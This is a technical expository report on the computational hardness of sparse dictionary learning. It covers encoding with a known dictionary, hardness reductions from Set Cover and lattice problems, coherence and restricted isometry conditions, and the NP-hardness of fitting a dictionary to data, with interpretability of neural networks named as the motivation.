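# Computational hardness of recovering a sparse dictionary

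## The recovery problem and what it means for it to be hard

Sparse dictionary learning is the problem of finding a set of unknown directions from samples that each combine only a few of them. The amounts in which each sample combines the directions are also unknown and must be inferred from the samples. The vision researchers Olshausen and Field first stated the problem formally in the 1990s, according to *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (2018), and engineers have since used learned dictionaries to denoise, sharpen and compress images. Some versions of the problem have fast algorithms with proven guarantees, while others are intractable under standard assumptions. Small changes in the problem statement can make a tractable version intractable, or the reverse, so the statement has to be exact.

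### The model

A sample is a vector y of d numbers, and the model is

y = Ax + noise.

The dictionary A is a d × m matrix that is the same for all samples. Its columns, called atoms, have length 1. The coefficient vector x changes from sample to sample and has m entries, only k of which are nonzero. An algorithm must recover A from N samples. If all atoms appear equally often, each is active in a fraction ρ = k/m of the samples. The dictionary is overcomplete when m exceeds d. In that case, the atoms cannot all be perpendicular to one another, and if one x satisfies Ax = y, infinitely many do. If the columns of Y are the noiseless samples and the columns of X are their coefficient vectors, the model becomes Y = AX.

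Theorems also require a distribution for x. In the Bernoulli–Gaussian model, each coefficient is independently nonzero with probability ρ, and the nonzero values are Gaussian. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) instead requires every nonzero coefficient to have magnitude between 1 and a constant, so that no active atom's contribution is too small to detect. In both models, recovery relies on the zeros in x. If all m coefficients were independent standard Gaussians, y would follow a centred Gaussian distribution, which depends only on its covariance AAᵀ. Replacing A by AR, for any rotation R, leaves that covariance unchanged, so no amount of data could distinguish A from AR.

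Even sparse coefficients leave the order and signs of the atoms undetermined. *Complete Dictionary Learning via $\ell^4$-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (2019) writes this ambiguity as Y = AX = (AP)(PᵀX), where P reorders the atoms and flips some of their signs. PᵀX has as many zeros as X, so A and AP fit the data equally well with equally sparse coefficients. One could also double an atom and halve its coefficients, so the model fixes each atom's length at 1. Recovery therefore means estimating every atom to within some error ε, after the best reordering and sign flips.

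### Three features in two dimensions

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example. Three atoms lie in the plane at 120° to each other: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Coefficients are never negative. Suppose only the second feature is active, with value 4, so x = (0, 4, 0) and y is about (−2, 3.46). Someone who knows A can recover x exactly by taking the inner product of y with each atom, which gives −2, 4 and −2, and setting the negative numbers to zero.

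If A is unknown, one sample is not enough to recover it, because (−2, 3.46) might be a multiple of one atom or a mixture of any two others. Many samples can be enough. If each feature is active in 10% of samples, independently and with varying positive values, then of 1,000 noiseless samples about 729 will be zero, 243 will have one active feature, 27 will have two and one will have all three. The 243 fall on three rays from the origin, about 80 on each, and the few with two active features scatter between the rays, so the atoms are visible in a plot of the data.

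In this example, the directions can be found even though some samples cannot be decoded. If all three features are active with equal values, the atoms cancel and y = 0, the same as when no feature is active. No decoder can distinguish these two cases, but such samples are rare and do not obscure the rays.

The plot is no longer useful in higher dimensions. Checking every direction in the plane to the nearest degree takes 360 tests, but the number of directions at a fixed resolution grows exponentially with d. And once a typical sample has several active atoms, hardly any sample lies on a ray. The samples still contain statistical evidence of the atoms. Arora and colleagues show that among the samples in which a given atom is active, the data vary much more along that atom than along other directions. But the algorithm is not told in advance which samples those are.

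### Why interpretability researchers want A

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal activations, which form a vector of d numbers at each layer. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network represents more than d features by using non-orthogonal directions for features that are rarely active together. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated features, so labelling neurons one by one is misleading. The columns of A would be the directions in which the network stores its features, and a researcher who knew them could monitor the features or change them to see the effect on the network's behaviour. Nobody has a list of these features, so researchers estimate the directions from activations, often with a sparse autoencoder (a small network that learns to reconstruct activations from a few active units). Shi and colleagues distinguish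 identifying the directions from reading feature values, and they warn that accurate reconstruction does not show that the directions have been identified.

### Four tasks under one name

People use "dictionary learning" and "sparse coding" loosely for at least four computational tasks, and a hardness result for one does not necessarily apply to the others.

Encoding is the problem of finding the sparsest x with Ax equal or close to y, given both A and y. For an arbitrary matrix A, this can be NP-hard (a term explained below). When the atoms are close to perpendicular and k is small enough, a linear program solves it.

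Fitting a dictionary to arbitrary data means finding, for any given matrix Y, matrices A and X such that AX = Y and X has as few nonzero entries as possible. The data need not come from a sparse dictionary. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, points out that the task is trivial if m may be as large as N, because every sample can then be an atom and needs only one coefficient. For smaller m, he proves that the task is NP-hard.

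Finding one hidden atom requires much less than finding all of them, because the output is a single direction. This problem matters partly because some algorithms for square dictionaries (m = d) recover A one column at a time, and partly because a lower bound for finding one atom also applies to finding all of them, since any algorithm that returns all atoms also returns one.

Recovering all atoms means finding a dictionary close to the true A that is assumed to have generated the samples. This is the task in the interpretability case, and it has fast algorithms in some regimes. For square dictionaries, *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) shows that on the order of d log d samples determine the coefficients, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for when the coefficients are sufficiently sparse. Arora and colleagues handle overcomplete dictionaries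 with nearly perpendicular atoms and k up to roughly √d. *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (Novikov, 2022) gives an algorithm for a well-conditioned class of overcomplete dictionaries with k up to d, apart from logarithmic factors.

These algorithms do not contradict Tillmann's theorem, which is about finding an optimal answer for every Y, including matrices that no random sparse model would plausibly produce. Popular methods for learning a dictionary alternate between encoding the data with the current guess at the dictionary and updating that guess, so they have to solve a possibly NP-hard problem at every step. Tillmann notes that this does not prove that learning the dictionary is hard, because another algorithm may work differently. The algorithm by Arora and colleagues, for example, first works out which samples share an atom, without knowing any atoms.

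### What NP-hardness means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Brute-force encoding tries every set of k atoms, which takes on the order of mᵏ attempts when k is small, so the power grows with k. For m = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets, and trying them all would take about eight million years at a billion sets per second. An algorithm with m³ steps would finish in one second at a billion steps per second.

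A reduction translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another in polynomial time, so that a solution to the second gives a solution to the first. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and P would equal NP, which few researchers believe.

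In Set Cover, for example, the input is d elements and m sets of them, and the goal is to pick as few sets as possible that together contain every element. Tillmann turns this into an encoding problem in which A has a 1 in row i and column j if set j contains element i, and a 0 otherwise, and every entry of y is 1. (Rescaling the columns to length 1 changes the values in x but not the number of nonzeros.) If Ax = y, then for each element the coefficients of the sets that contain it add up to 1, so at least one of them is nonzero. The sets with nonzero coefficients therefore form a cover. Conversely, if some of the sets together contain every element exactly once, setting their coefficients to 1 and the rest to 0 solves Ax = y.

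The same construction shows that accepting a slightly worse answer may not make the problem easier. An encoder has approximation factor c if its answer always has at most c times as many nonzeros as the sparsest one. For any fixed α between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish Set Cover instances where some k sets contain every element exactly once from instances where every cover needs at least (1 − α) ln(d) · k sets. An encoder with a factor below (1 − α) ln d would distinguish them, so no such encoder runs in polynomial time unless P = NP. At d = 1,000, ln d is about 7.

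### Typical inputs and planted models

These hardness results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare. The matrices in the Set Cover construction have columns that overlap in a pattern set by another hard problem, and a random dictionary doesn't have that structure. Some NP-hard problems are easy on random inputs. For example, deciding whether a graph has a path that visits every vertex exactly once is NP-complete (NP-hard and in NP), but it takes only linear time on average on random graphs, a known result restated in *Algorithmic Applications of Hypergraph and Partition Containers* (2022). *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) calls it a major open question whether P ≠ NP would make even one problem in NP hard on typical inputs.

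A claim of average-case hardness must specify a distribution of inputs. The usual choice is a planted model, in which a structure is hidden at random in noise and the algorithm is given the result. The model y = Ax + noise with random A and x is one example. The best-studied is planted clique, which Wein (2025) uses throughout *Computational Complexity of Statistics*. Each pair of n vertices is joined with probability 1/2, then s vertices are chosen at random and all joined to each other. The goal is to find those s vertices. They must be chosen at random because an algorithm could otherwise have the answer built in.

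By chance alone, such a graph contains a fully joined group of about 2 log₂ n vertices, and a smaller planted group is lost among the accidental ones. Above that size the graph determines the answer and exhaustive search finds it, in a number of steps like n to the power log n, which is more than polynomial. The known polynomial-time algorithms need s to be of order √n. For a million vertices the two thresholds are about 40 and 1,000. (The second is only an order of magnitude, because a higher but still fixed power of n in the running time lets s drop to any fixed fraction of √n.)

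The range between the thresholds is a statistical-computational gap, where the data determine the answer but no polynomial-time algorithm is known or expected to find it. In dictionary learning, the gap would be a range of N, k, m and noise levels in which the samples determine A but every polynomial-time algorithm fails. Proving outright that no such algorithm exists would settle P versus NP, and Wein adds that current tools cannot derive such hardness even by assuming P ≠ NP. Researchers instead reduce from planted clique or a similar problem they believe to be hard, or prove that a broad family of algorithms fails, such as low-degree polynomials in the data, statistical queries or sum-of-squares programs.

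### Detection, recovery and certification

An algorithm for a planted model can have one of three goals. Detection means telling planted data from pure noise. Recovery means finding the planted structure. Certification, or refutation, means proving that the structure is absent from pure noise. A certification algorithm may fail to give a proof on rare inputs, but it must never certify that the structure is absent when it is present.

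Certification is the least familiar of these, and planted clique gives an example. It uses a matrix with +1 for each joined pair of vertices, −1 for each unjoined pair and 0 on the diagonal. If the graph has a clique of size s, the matrix's largest eigenvalue is at least s − 1. For a random graph, the largest eigenvalue is of order √n. So when s is a large enough multiple of √n, computing this eigenvalue usually proves that a random graph has no clique of size s.

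A recovery algorithm normally also solves detection, because one can run it, check whether its output is a clique, and answer "planted" if it is. A certification algorithm also solves detection, so if detection is hard, recovery and certification are hard too. Wein cautions that the argument is less clear for approximate recovery, which is the kind one can hope for when samples are noisy.

The converse fails. If the planted group is merely denser than the rest of the graph, counting all the edges can reveal that it exists without showing where it is. *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* (2023) gives evidence, based on the conjectured hardness of a planted clique variant, that recovery remains hard in part of the range where counting edges works. Certification can also be harder than recovery. Wein reports an example in which the hidden structure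 is a colouring with c colours, for a large constant c, in a graph where each vertex has D neighbours. Detection and partial recovery become easy once D exceeds c², but certification becomes easy only once D exceeds 4c². A proof that certification is hard therefore doesn't show that recovering a dictionary is hard.

### What to ask of a hardness claim

What it means for dictionary learning to be hard depends on which of the four tasks is meant, whether the goal is detection, recovery or certification, and which inputs are allowed. Theorems about every matrix Y differ greatly from theorems about samples from a random dictionary with independent coefficients, and activations from a trained network fit neither description exactly.

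The number of samples, N, and the noise both matter. A problem can be hard at one N and easy at a larger one. The algorithm by Arora and colleagues needs a number of samples that grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε when there is no noise, but like 1/ε² with Gaussian noise, where ε is the permitted error in each atom.

Finally, hardness results differ in which algorithms they rule out. If P ≠ NP, an NP-hardness theorem rules out all polynomial-time algorithms, but only in the worst case. Most average-case lower bounds cover only one family of algorithms, so a fast algorithm outside that family may still succeed. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, give the example of estimating a hidden direction from noisy four-dimensional arrays. Statistical query algorithms need at least on the order of d³ samples for this problem, while an efficient method based on eigenvectors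 or singular vectors succeeds with about d².

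## Encoding data with a known dictionary

Encoding is the search for the sparsest x with Ax equal or close to y when A is known. Statisticians call this problem sparse linear regression and call A the design matrix. They treat each coordinate of y as one measurement, so their sample size is d in this report's notation, and their number of variables is m. Most hardness results for encoding come from the literature on sparse linear regression.

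### A set-cover instance

In Tillmann's reduction, each row of A stands for an element, each column for a set, and every entry of y is 1. Take five elements and the four sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {2, 3, 4} and {3}. Ax = y then consists of five equations, one per element:

- element 1: x₁ = 1
- element 2: x₁ + x₃ = 1
- element 3: x₁ + x₃ + x₄ = 1
- element 4: x₂ + x₃ = 1
- element 5: x₂ = 1

The only solution is x = (1, 1, 0, 0). Its two nonzeros mark the first two sets, which together contain every element once.

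If we add element 3 to the second set, it becomes {3, 4, 5}. The first two sets still cover every element, but both now contain 3, so the third equation becomes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 1. The other four equations still force x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, so x₄ must be −1. The only encoding therefore has three nonzeros, even though the smallest cover has two sets. Without the fourth set, there would be no encoding.

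So a cover with overlaps may not give an encoding of the same size, and if the reduction started from arbitrary Set Cover instances, a long encoding would not prove that all covers are large. Tillmann therefore starts from the instances described earlier, in which the small cover, if there is one, is exact. Each instance is built from a logical formula and has a small exact cover only if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is the standard NP-hard problem.

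*Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014) credits an earlier proof that encoding is NP-hard to Natarajan (1995) and notes a similar result by Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda (1997). Natarajan reduced from the problem of deciding whether some of a given collection of three-element sets contain each element exactly once. If d/3 of these sets cover all d elements, none of them can overlap, so the cover is exact. Natarajan's theorem also allows a small encoding error. An uncovered element leaves a 0 in Ax where y has a 1, so any x with error below 1 still gives a cover.

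### Allowing extra atoms and a poor fit

In practice, a few unnecessary atoms and an imperfect fit would often be acceptable, but Foster and colleagues show that the problem stays hard even with generous allowances for both. Their input is a matrix of zeros and ones in which some k columns are guaranteed to combine to give the all-ones vector exactly. The algorithm may use up to k · 2^(log^(1−δ) m) atoms, and its squared error can be up to m^(C₁) · d^(1−C₂), where δ, C₁ and C₂ are any positive constants. The factor multiplying k grows faster than any power of log m but more slowly than any power of m.

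The theorem assumes that some problems in NP have no randomised algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning n raised to a power of log n. This assumption is standard, but stronger than P ≠ NP. *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization* (Price, Silwal and Zhou, 2022) assumes only P ≠ NP, but its hardness result covers only encoders that exceed k by at most a constant factor and whose error is at most a multiple of the smallest achievable error. When an exact encoding exists, the smallest achievable error is zero, so the encoder's error must also be zero.

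The theorem by Foster and colleagues allows a large error, given that the useless answer x = 0 has a squared error of only d. A simpler theorem in the same paper shows how repeated rows can produce such an allowance. If no permitted number of columns forms a cover, then at least one coordinate of Ax is 0, so the squared error is at least 1. Stacking copies of A on top of one another multiplies this error by the number of copies. With 100 rows and 101 copies, d is 10,100 and the squared error is at least 101, which is more than √d. The large allowance therefore comes partly from repeated rows, which one would not expect in a dictionary learned from data.

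A greedy algorithm for Set Cover always comes within a factor of about ln d of the smallest cover, so the plain reduction from Set Cover cannot prove hardness for encoders allowed more than that factor times the optimal number of atoms. But an encoder must find a linear combination of atoms close to the all-ones vector, which is harder than finding a cover. Foster and colleagues use this difference to build hard instances from much smaller collections of elements, which lets them prove hardness for larger factors.

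### Brute force is close to optimal in the worst case

NP-hardness rules out polynomial time when k can grow, but it doesn't rule out algorithms much faster than trying all mᵏ supports. Gupte and Vaikuntanathan (2022) show in *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* that for any fixed k of at least 4, encoding takes about mᵏ steps, up to a factor smaller than any fixed power of m. This assumes the conjecture that finding the k vertices with the smallest total edge weight, among those all joined to each other in a weighted graph of m vertices, takes about mᵏ steps.

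In the reduction, each vertex becomes an atom, which is a column of A. For each pair of vertices without an edge, A has a row with 2α in those two columns and 0 elsewhere, where α is a large number, and the target for that row is α. If all coefficients are 0 or 1, the squared error in the row is α² when at most one of the two coefficients is 1. When both are 1, the error is 9α², which is too large for any good solution. Rows for pairs joined by an edge work the same way, with the weight of the edge in place of α². Another k rows force exactly k coefficients to be nonzero and close to 1. The nonzero coefficients in the best encoding then identify the group of k vertices, all joined to each other, with the smallest total edge weight.

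The bound applies when even the best encoding has some error. For exact encodings, Gupte and Vaikuntanathan cite an algorithm that takes about m^(k−1) steps. Price and colleagues reduce the exponent to about k/2 if an exact encoding exists and the answer may miss y by a small ε. They store combinations of k/2 atoms and, for each one, search for another that brings the sum close to y. For m = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 8.3 × 10¹² sets of five atoms, compared with 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. The running time also grows as ε shrinks, and the exponent still increases with k.

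### Coherence

All of these proofs use a dictionary chosen for the proof. An encoder can do far better if the atoms are close to perpendicular. The coherence μ measures this as the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. It is 0 when all the atoms are perpendicular and 1 when the dictionary contains the same atom twice.

Orthogonal matching pursuit is a simple greedy encoder. It picks the atom with the largest absolute inner product with y, fits y as well as possible with the atoms picked so far, subtracts the fit, and repeats the process on the remainder. To see when the first pick is right, suppose that y combines k atoms exactly and that the largest coefficient has size c. The inner product of y with that coefficient's atom is at least c − (k − 1)μc in size, since each of the other k − 1 active atoms can cancel at most μc. For an inactive atom, the inner product is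 at most kμc. An active atom therefore wins if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, or

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Wang and Shim (2011) point out in *A Simple Proof of the Mutual Incoherence Condition for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* that each later step poses the same problem as the first. The remainder is still a combination of the same k atoms, so the next atom picked is also one of those k. It must be a new one because the remainder is perpendicular to every atom already picked. After k steps, the algorithm has found all k atoms.

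With μ = 0.1, the condition allows k up to 5. The three atoms at 120° from the earlier example have μ = 0.5, so the condition allows only k = 1. The same condition guarantees that basis pursuit, a linear program that minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients subject to Ax = y, succeeds. With noise, *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) gives the stricter condition (4k − 1)μ < 1 for a stable version of basis pursuit.

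No algorithm can improve on the bound for all dictionaries. In a dictionary made of the four unit vectors pointing from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, each pair of atoms has inner product −1/3, so μ = 1/3 and the condition requires k < 2. The four atoms add up to zero, so a₁ + a₂ = −a₃ − a₄, and this vector has two encodings that each use two atoms, with none in common. Wang and Shim use the same construction in higher dimensions to show that the bound is tight for every k.

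Coherence is a weak basis for a guarantee because it cannot be very small in an overcomplete dictionary. The average squared inner product between different atoms is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). For d = 1,000 and m = 2,000, this makes μ at least 0.022, so the condition cannot guarantee recovery for k above 22. In general, the largest k it can cover is about √d.

Some of this limit comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every possible x. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen, 2014) shows that if the nonzero coefficients fall off steeply in size, the requirement relaxes towards μ < 1/k, which roughly doubles the largest allowed k. For coefficient vectors drawn at random, *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* describes a result by Tropp that allows k up to about 1/μ², apart from a logarithmic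 factor, which is almost d when μ is near 1/√d.

### Restricted isometry

Coherence only looks at pairs of atoms. The restricted isometry property concerns larger groups. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most k nonzeros, so that A nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. The smallest δ that works is called δₖ. If two different vectors with k nonzeros had the same image under A, their difference would have at most 2k nonzeros and an image of length zero, so δ₂ₖ < 1 already guarantees that the encoding is unique. Candès proved in 2008 that basis pursuit finds it whenever δ₂ₖ is below about 0.41. Low coherence implies restricted isometry, because δₖ is at most (k − 1)μ, as Wang and Shim show, but a dictionary can have the property for far larger k than its coherence suggests. According to Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020), in *The Average-Case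 Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property*, a random Gaussian dictionary almost always has it for k up to the order of δ²d/log m.

Restricted isometry is hard to confirm for a particular dictionary. Computing μ takes about m² inner products, but checking restricted isometry directly means examining every group of k atoms. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012) proved in *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* that the general problem is NP-hard. *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property* (2014) extends this result to approximate answers, assuming the small-set expansion hypothesis, a conjecture about graphs whose truth the paper describes as uncertain.

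Random dictionaries do not seem to be much easier to certify. Wang, Berthet and Plan (2016) give evidence in *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* that, in certain regimes where δ tends to zero, no polynomial-time algorithm can certify the restricted isometry property for most random matrices that have it. Ding and colleagues extend the evidence to fixed δ. The barrier again appears to be at k of about √d.

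Low coherence μ may give a proof that encoding with a learned dictionary works for up to about √d active atoms. With more active atoms, fast encoders may well succeed, but no efficient way to prove this in advance is known. A failed check is weak evidence that encoding is hard, especially since a single pair of similar atoms can make μ large even when the other atoms are nearly perpendicular.

### When atoms are correlated

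The usual encoder for noisy data is the Lasso, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. Its guarantees depend on the restricted eigenvalue γ, the largest number for which ‖Ax‖² ≥ γ‖x‖² holds for all nearly sparse x. If two atoms have inner product 0.99, they nearly cancel when their coefficients are 1 and −1. Then ‖Ax‖² is 0.02 and ‖x‖² is 2, so γ is at most 0.01.

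Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2014), in *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression*, compare how accurately different encoders predict the noiseless sample Ax. With noise of variance σ² in each coordinate, exhaustive search achieves a mean squared error of about σ²k log(m)/d for any dictionary. The guarantee for the Lasso is worse by a factor of 1/γ², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.01. The paper proves that for some dictionaries, every polynomial-time algorithm that outputs at most k atoms does about as badly as the Lasso guarantee on some x, assuming that not every NP problem has polynomial-size circuits. Unlike in Natarajan's proof, the dictionary is fixed before anyone chooses the algorithm, but x is still a worst case.

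Correlated atoms do not always make prediction harder. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with a duplicated column. Its restricted eigenvalue is zero, yet the duplicate makes it no harder to predict Ax, because an encoder can use either copy. But no encoder can tell which copy was active, and when the atoms stand for features in a neural network, researchers often want to know which ones were active.

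To study typical dictionaries, researchers let the rows of A be independent Gaussian vectors with covariance Σ. The entries of Σ determine the inner products between atoms, up to random fluctuation. If Σ is the identity, the Lasso needs d to be only on the order of k log m. For general Σ, there was little evidence of hardness until recently. In *Distributional Hardness Against Preconditioned Lasso via Erasure-Robust Designs*, Kelner, Koehler and colleagues (2022) built a distribution of dictionaries and sparse coefficients on which the Lasso almost always fails unless d is of order m. This remains true after any invertible change of basis chosen in advance from Σ. They thought it quite plausible that an algorithm tailored to these instances would succeed.

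### Hardness from lattice problems

*Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) gave the first average-case evidence of hardness that applies to all efficient algorithms. Its reduction uses a decoding problem on lattices. A lattice is the set of whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, and the decoding problem is to find the lattice point close to a given target. Problems of this kind underlie the new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The reduction uses a version in which every coefficient is +1 or −1.

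An encoder need not return whole numbers, so the reduction has to express them through sparsity. It divides the r signs of an r-dimensional lattice point into k blocks and creates one atom for every possible pattern of signs in each block. With r = 40 and k = 10, each block has four signs and 16 patterns, giving 160 atoms. In A, k extra rows force the encoder to pick one atom from each block, which fixes all r signs. The correlations between atoms come from the lattice basis.

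Babai's rounding algorithm, the standard simple decoder, writes the target in terms of the basis and rounds each coefficient. It tolerates less noise when the basis is ill-conditioned, much as the Lasso gets worse when γ is small. Gupte and colleagues prove that an encoder with a sufficiently better dependence on γ than the Lasso would give a correspondingly better decoder than Babai's. Combining this with known lattice results gives a distribution of encoding problems that is hard on average if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. The dictionaries in these problems are very ill-conditioned, though y still determines the answer. The theorem covers only encoders that output k atoms, so it leaves open whether a dense x̂ could predict Ax efficiently.

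### Encoders that may use every atom

Buhai, Ding and Tiegel (2024) address that question in *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression*. Exhaustive search needs d to be on the order of k log(m/k) to reach a small fixed prediction error. They give evidence that efficient algorithms need d to be roughly k² or m, whichever is smaller, even if their output doesn't have to be sparse. For k = 100 and m = 100,000, ignoring constants, exhaustive search needs a d of about 700, while efficient algorithms would need about 10,000.

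The argument starts from the problem of detecting whether d random vectors are pure Gaussian noise or have unusually low variance along a hidden direction u, which has k + 1 nonzero entries, including the first. In the extreme case where the variance along u is zero, the matrix Z with these vectors as rows satisfies Zu = 0, so its first column is an exact linear combination of k others. The argument treats the first column as y and the remaining columns as the dictionary. A good encoder predicts y almost perfectly if u is present, but predicts something close to zero if the data are pure noise, because y is then independent of the dictionary. Its output therefore distinguishes the two cases, no matter how many atoms it uses. A further step in the paper handles known, nonzero noise.

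The conclusion depends on the assumption that this detection problem is hard when d is well below k². Buhai and colleagues support this assumption with lower bounds against low-degree polynomials and statistical queries. The Lasso solves their instances once d is about k² log m, so proving a larger gap would require a different construction. For general Σ, no known polynomial-time algorithm works with d much smaller than m, and the smallest d that suffices for such an algorithm may be anywhere between k² and m.

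*Linear Functional Testing with General Loadings in Sparse Regression* (2026) gives low-degree evidence that the k² barrier also appears, for k above about √d, in a different task: testing the value of a weighted sum of the coefficients when Σ is unknown. In *Lasso with Latents*, Kelner, Koehler and colleagues (2024) study atoms whose correlations come from unobserved common causes. The ordinary Lasso can fail on such atoms, but after an efficient algorithm rescales them, it succeeds with d growing at most like k², apart from other factors.

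### Random supports

*Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos, 2025) proves the strongest positive result. It allows essentially any dictionary, with no restriction on the correlations, but assumes that the k active atoms are a uniformly random subset. Its algorithm predicts Ax to within a fixed error in polynomial time, with d growing like k⁴ log m and only a very weak dependence on how ill-conditioned A is. The algorithm works by finding a change of basis in which the coefficients are small outside a short, known list of positions.

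This is consistent with the lattice result because the algorithm may fail on a small fraction of supports. In the example with 160 atoms, every valid encoding uses exactly one atom from each of ten blocks, and a random set of ten atoms does that only about once in 2,000 draws. Reducing the fraction of supports on which the algorithm may fail requires more coordinates and more time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that in any hard instance, the choice of active atoms must depend on the correlations in the dictionary.

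Correlated atoms therefore remove the general guarantee of fast encoding, but they do not by themselves make a problem hard. The difficulty depends on how the active sets relate to the correlations. If similar atoms tend to be active together, or only special combinations occur, the random-support theorem no longer applies, and the lattice construction shows how hard encoding can be. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only an accurate prediction of Ax, and when atoms are nearly parallel, a prediction can be accurate even if it uses the wrong ones.

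## Fitting a dictionary to arbitrary data

Fitting an arbitrary data matrix Y with as few nonzero coefficients as possible is NP-hard when m is smaller than N. The hard encoding steps in popular algorithms are poor evidence for this, because a fitting algorithm chooses its own dictionary and may avoid the ones that make encoding hard. Fitting can also be hard when encoding is easy. Tillmann proves NP-hardness when A is square and invertible, even though each sample then has exactly one encoding, A⁻¹y, which Gaussian elimination finds quickly.

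### Matrix sparsification

The proof starts from matrix sparsification. Given a d × N matrix M of rank d, with N > d, the goal is to choose an invertible d × d matrix B so that BM has as few nonzeros as possible. S. T. McCormick proved this NP-hard in a 1983 thesis, by a reduction from the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

Sparsification becomes a fitting problem when Y = M and m = d. Because M has rank d, the atoms must span all d dimensions, so A is invertible and X = A⁻¹M. Choosing A is then the same as choosing B = A⁻¹, which gives X = BM. The reduction therefore preserves the relative excess in nonzeros. For example, if X has 10% more nonzeros than necessary, so does BM.

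For example, let M have the rows (1, 2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, −1, 1). Its columns are the samples (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, −1) and (3, 1), and all eight entries are nonzero. Each row of BM contains the inner products of one row b of B with the four samples, so it has a zero wherever a sample is perpendicular to b.

- b = (1, −1) is perpendicular to the first two samples and gives (0, 0, 2, 2).
- b = (1, 1) is perpendicular to the third sample and gives (2, 4, 0, 4).

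That leaves five nonzeros, the fewest possible for any B. The rows of B cannot be multiples of each other, so they cannot both be perpendicular to the same sample. Only the first two samples share a line, so one row can be perpendicular to at most two samples and the other to at most one. Inverting B gives atoms in the directions (1, −1) and (1, 1). Three of the samples are each a multiple of a single atom, and the fourth is (1, −1) + (2, 2).

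If the second row of B is b = (1, −3), BM also has five nonzeros, and the atoms point along (3, 1) and (1, 1). Either dictionary is a valid solution to the fitting problem, even if only one of them generated the data.

In two dimensions, counting the samples on each line through the origin is enough. In d dimensions, each row of B maps the samples in some (d − 1)-dimensional subspace to zero, and any d − 1 samples may span a candidate subspace. For d = 20 and N = 100, there are about 1.3 × 10²⁰ candidates.

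*Matrix sparsification and the sparse null space problem* (Gottlieb and Neylon, 2010) describes a greedy algorithm that chooses rows one at a time, each the sparsest possible row independent of those already chosen. The result is optimal, so all the difficulty lies in finding each sparse row. The paper also shows that a perfect encoder could find these rows in polynomial time, but that encoder would use a dictionary of N atoms computed from the data rather than the d atoms to be learned.

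### Approximate fits

Gottlieb and Neylon prove that finding even a nearly sparsest matrix is hard. They start from the problem of violating as few equations as possible in a linear system whose equations cannot all hold at once. For a system with n unknowns, they build a matrix that contains about n⁴ copies of the right-hand side. Row operations can subtract a combination of the system's columns from each copy, which leaves one nonzero for every violated equation. Multipliers on the copies keep them from cancelling one another. The rest of the matrix has only about n³ vectors, so the copies account for most of the nonzeros, and a good sparsification gives a good solution of the equations.

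This hardness result carries over to dictionary fitting because fitting and sparsification minimize the same number of nonzeros. Tillmann concludes that, unless every problem in NP has a deterministic quasi-polynomial algorithm, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a number of nonzeros within a factor 2^(log^(1−δ) d) of the optimum, for any δ > 0. Gottlieb and Neylon had stated the result with an exponent of about 1/2 in place of 1 − δ. Tillmann got the larger factor from a closer reading of their proof and of an earlier theorem it uses.

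Using the coordinate axes as atoms always comes within a factor d of the optimum, because a nonzero sample needs at least one coefficient in any dictionary and at most d in this one. Tillmann's factor grows more slowly than any power of d, so the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm with a factor of, say, √d. If one assumes only P ≠ NP, no algorithm can get within a factor 1 + ε for every ε > 0 in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε, but Tillmann leaves open whether some constant factor is achievable.

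### Overcomplete dictionaries and membership in NP

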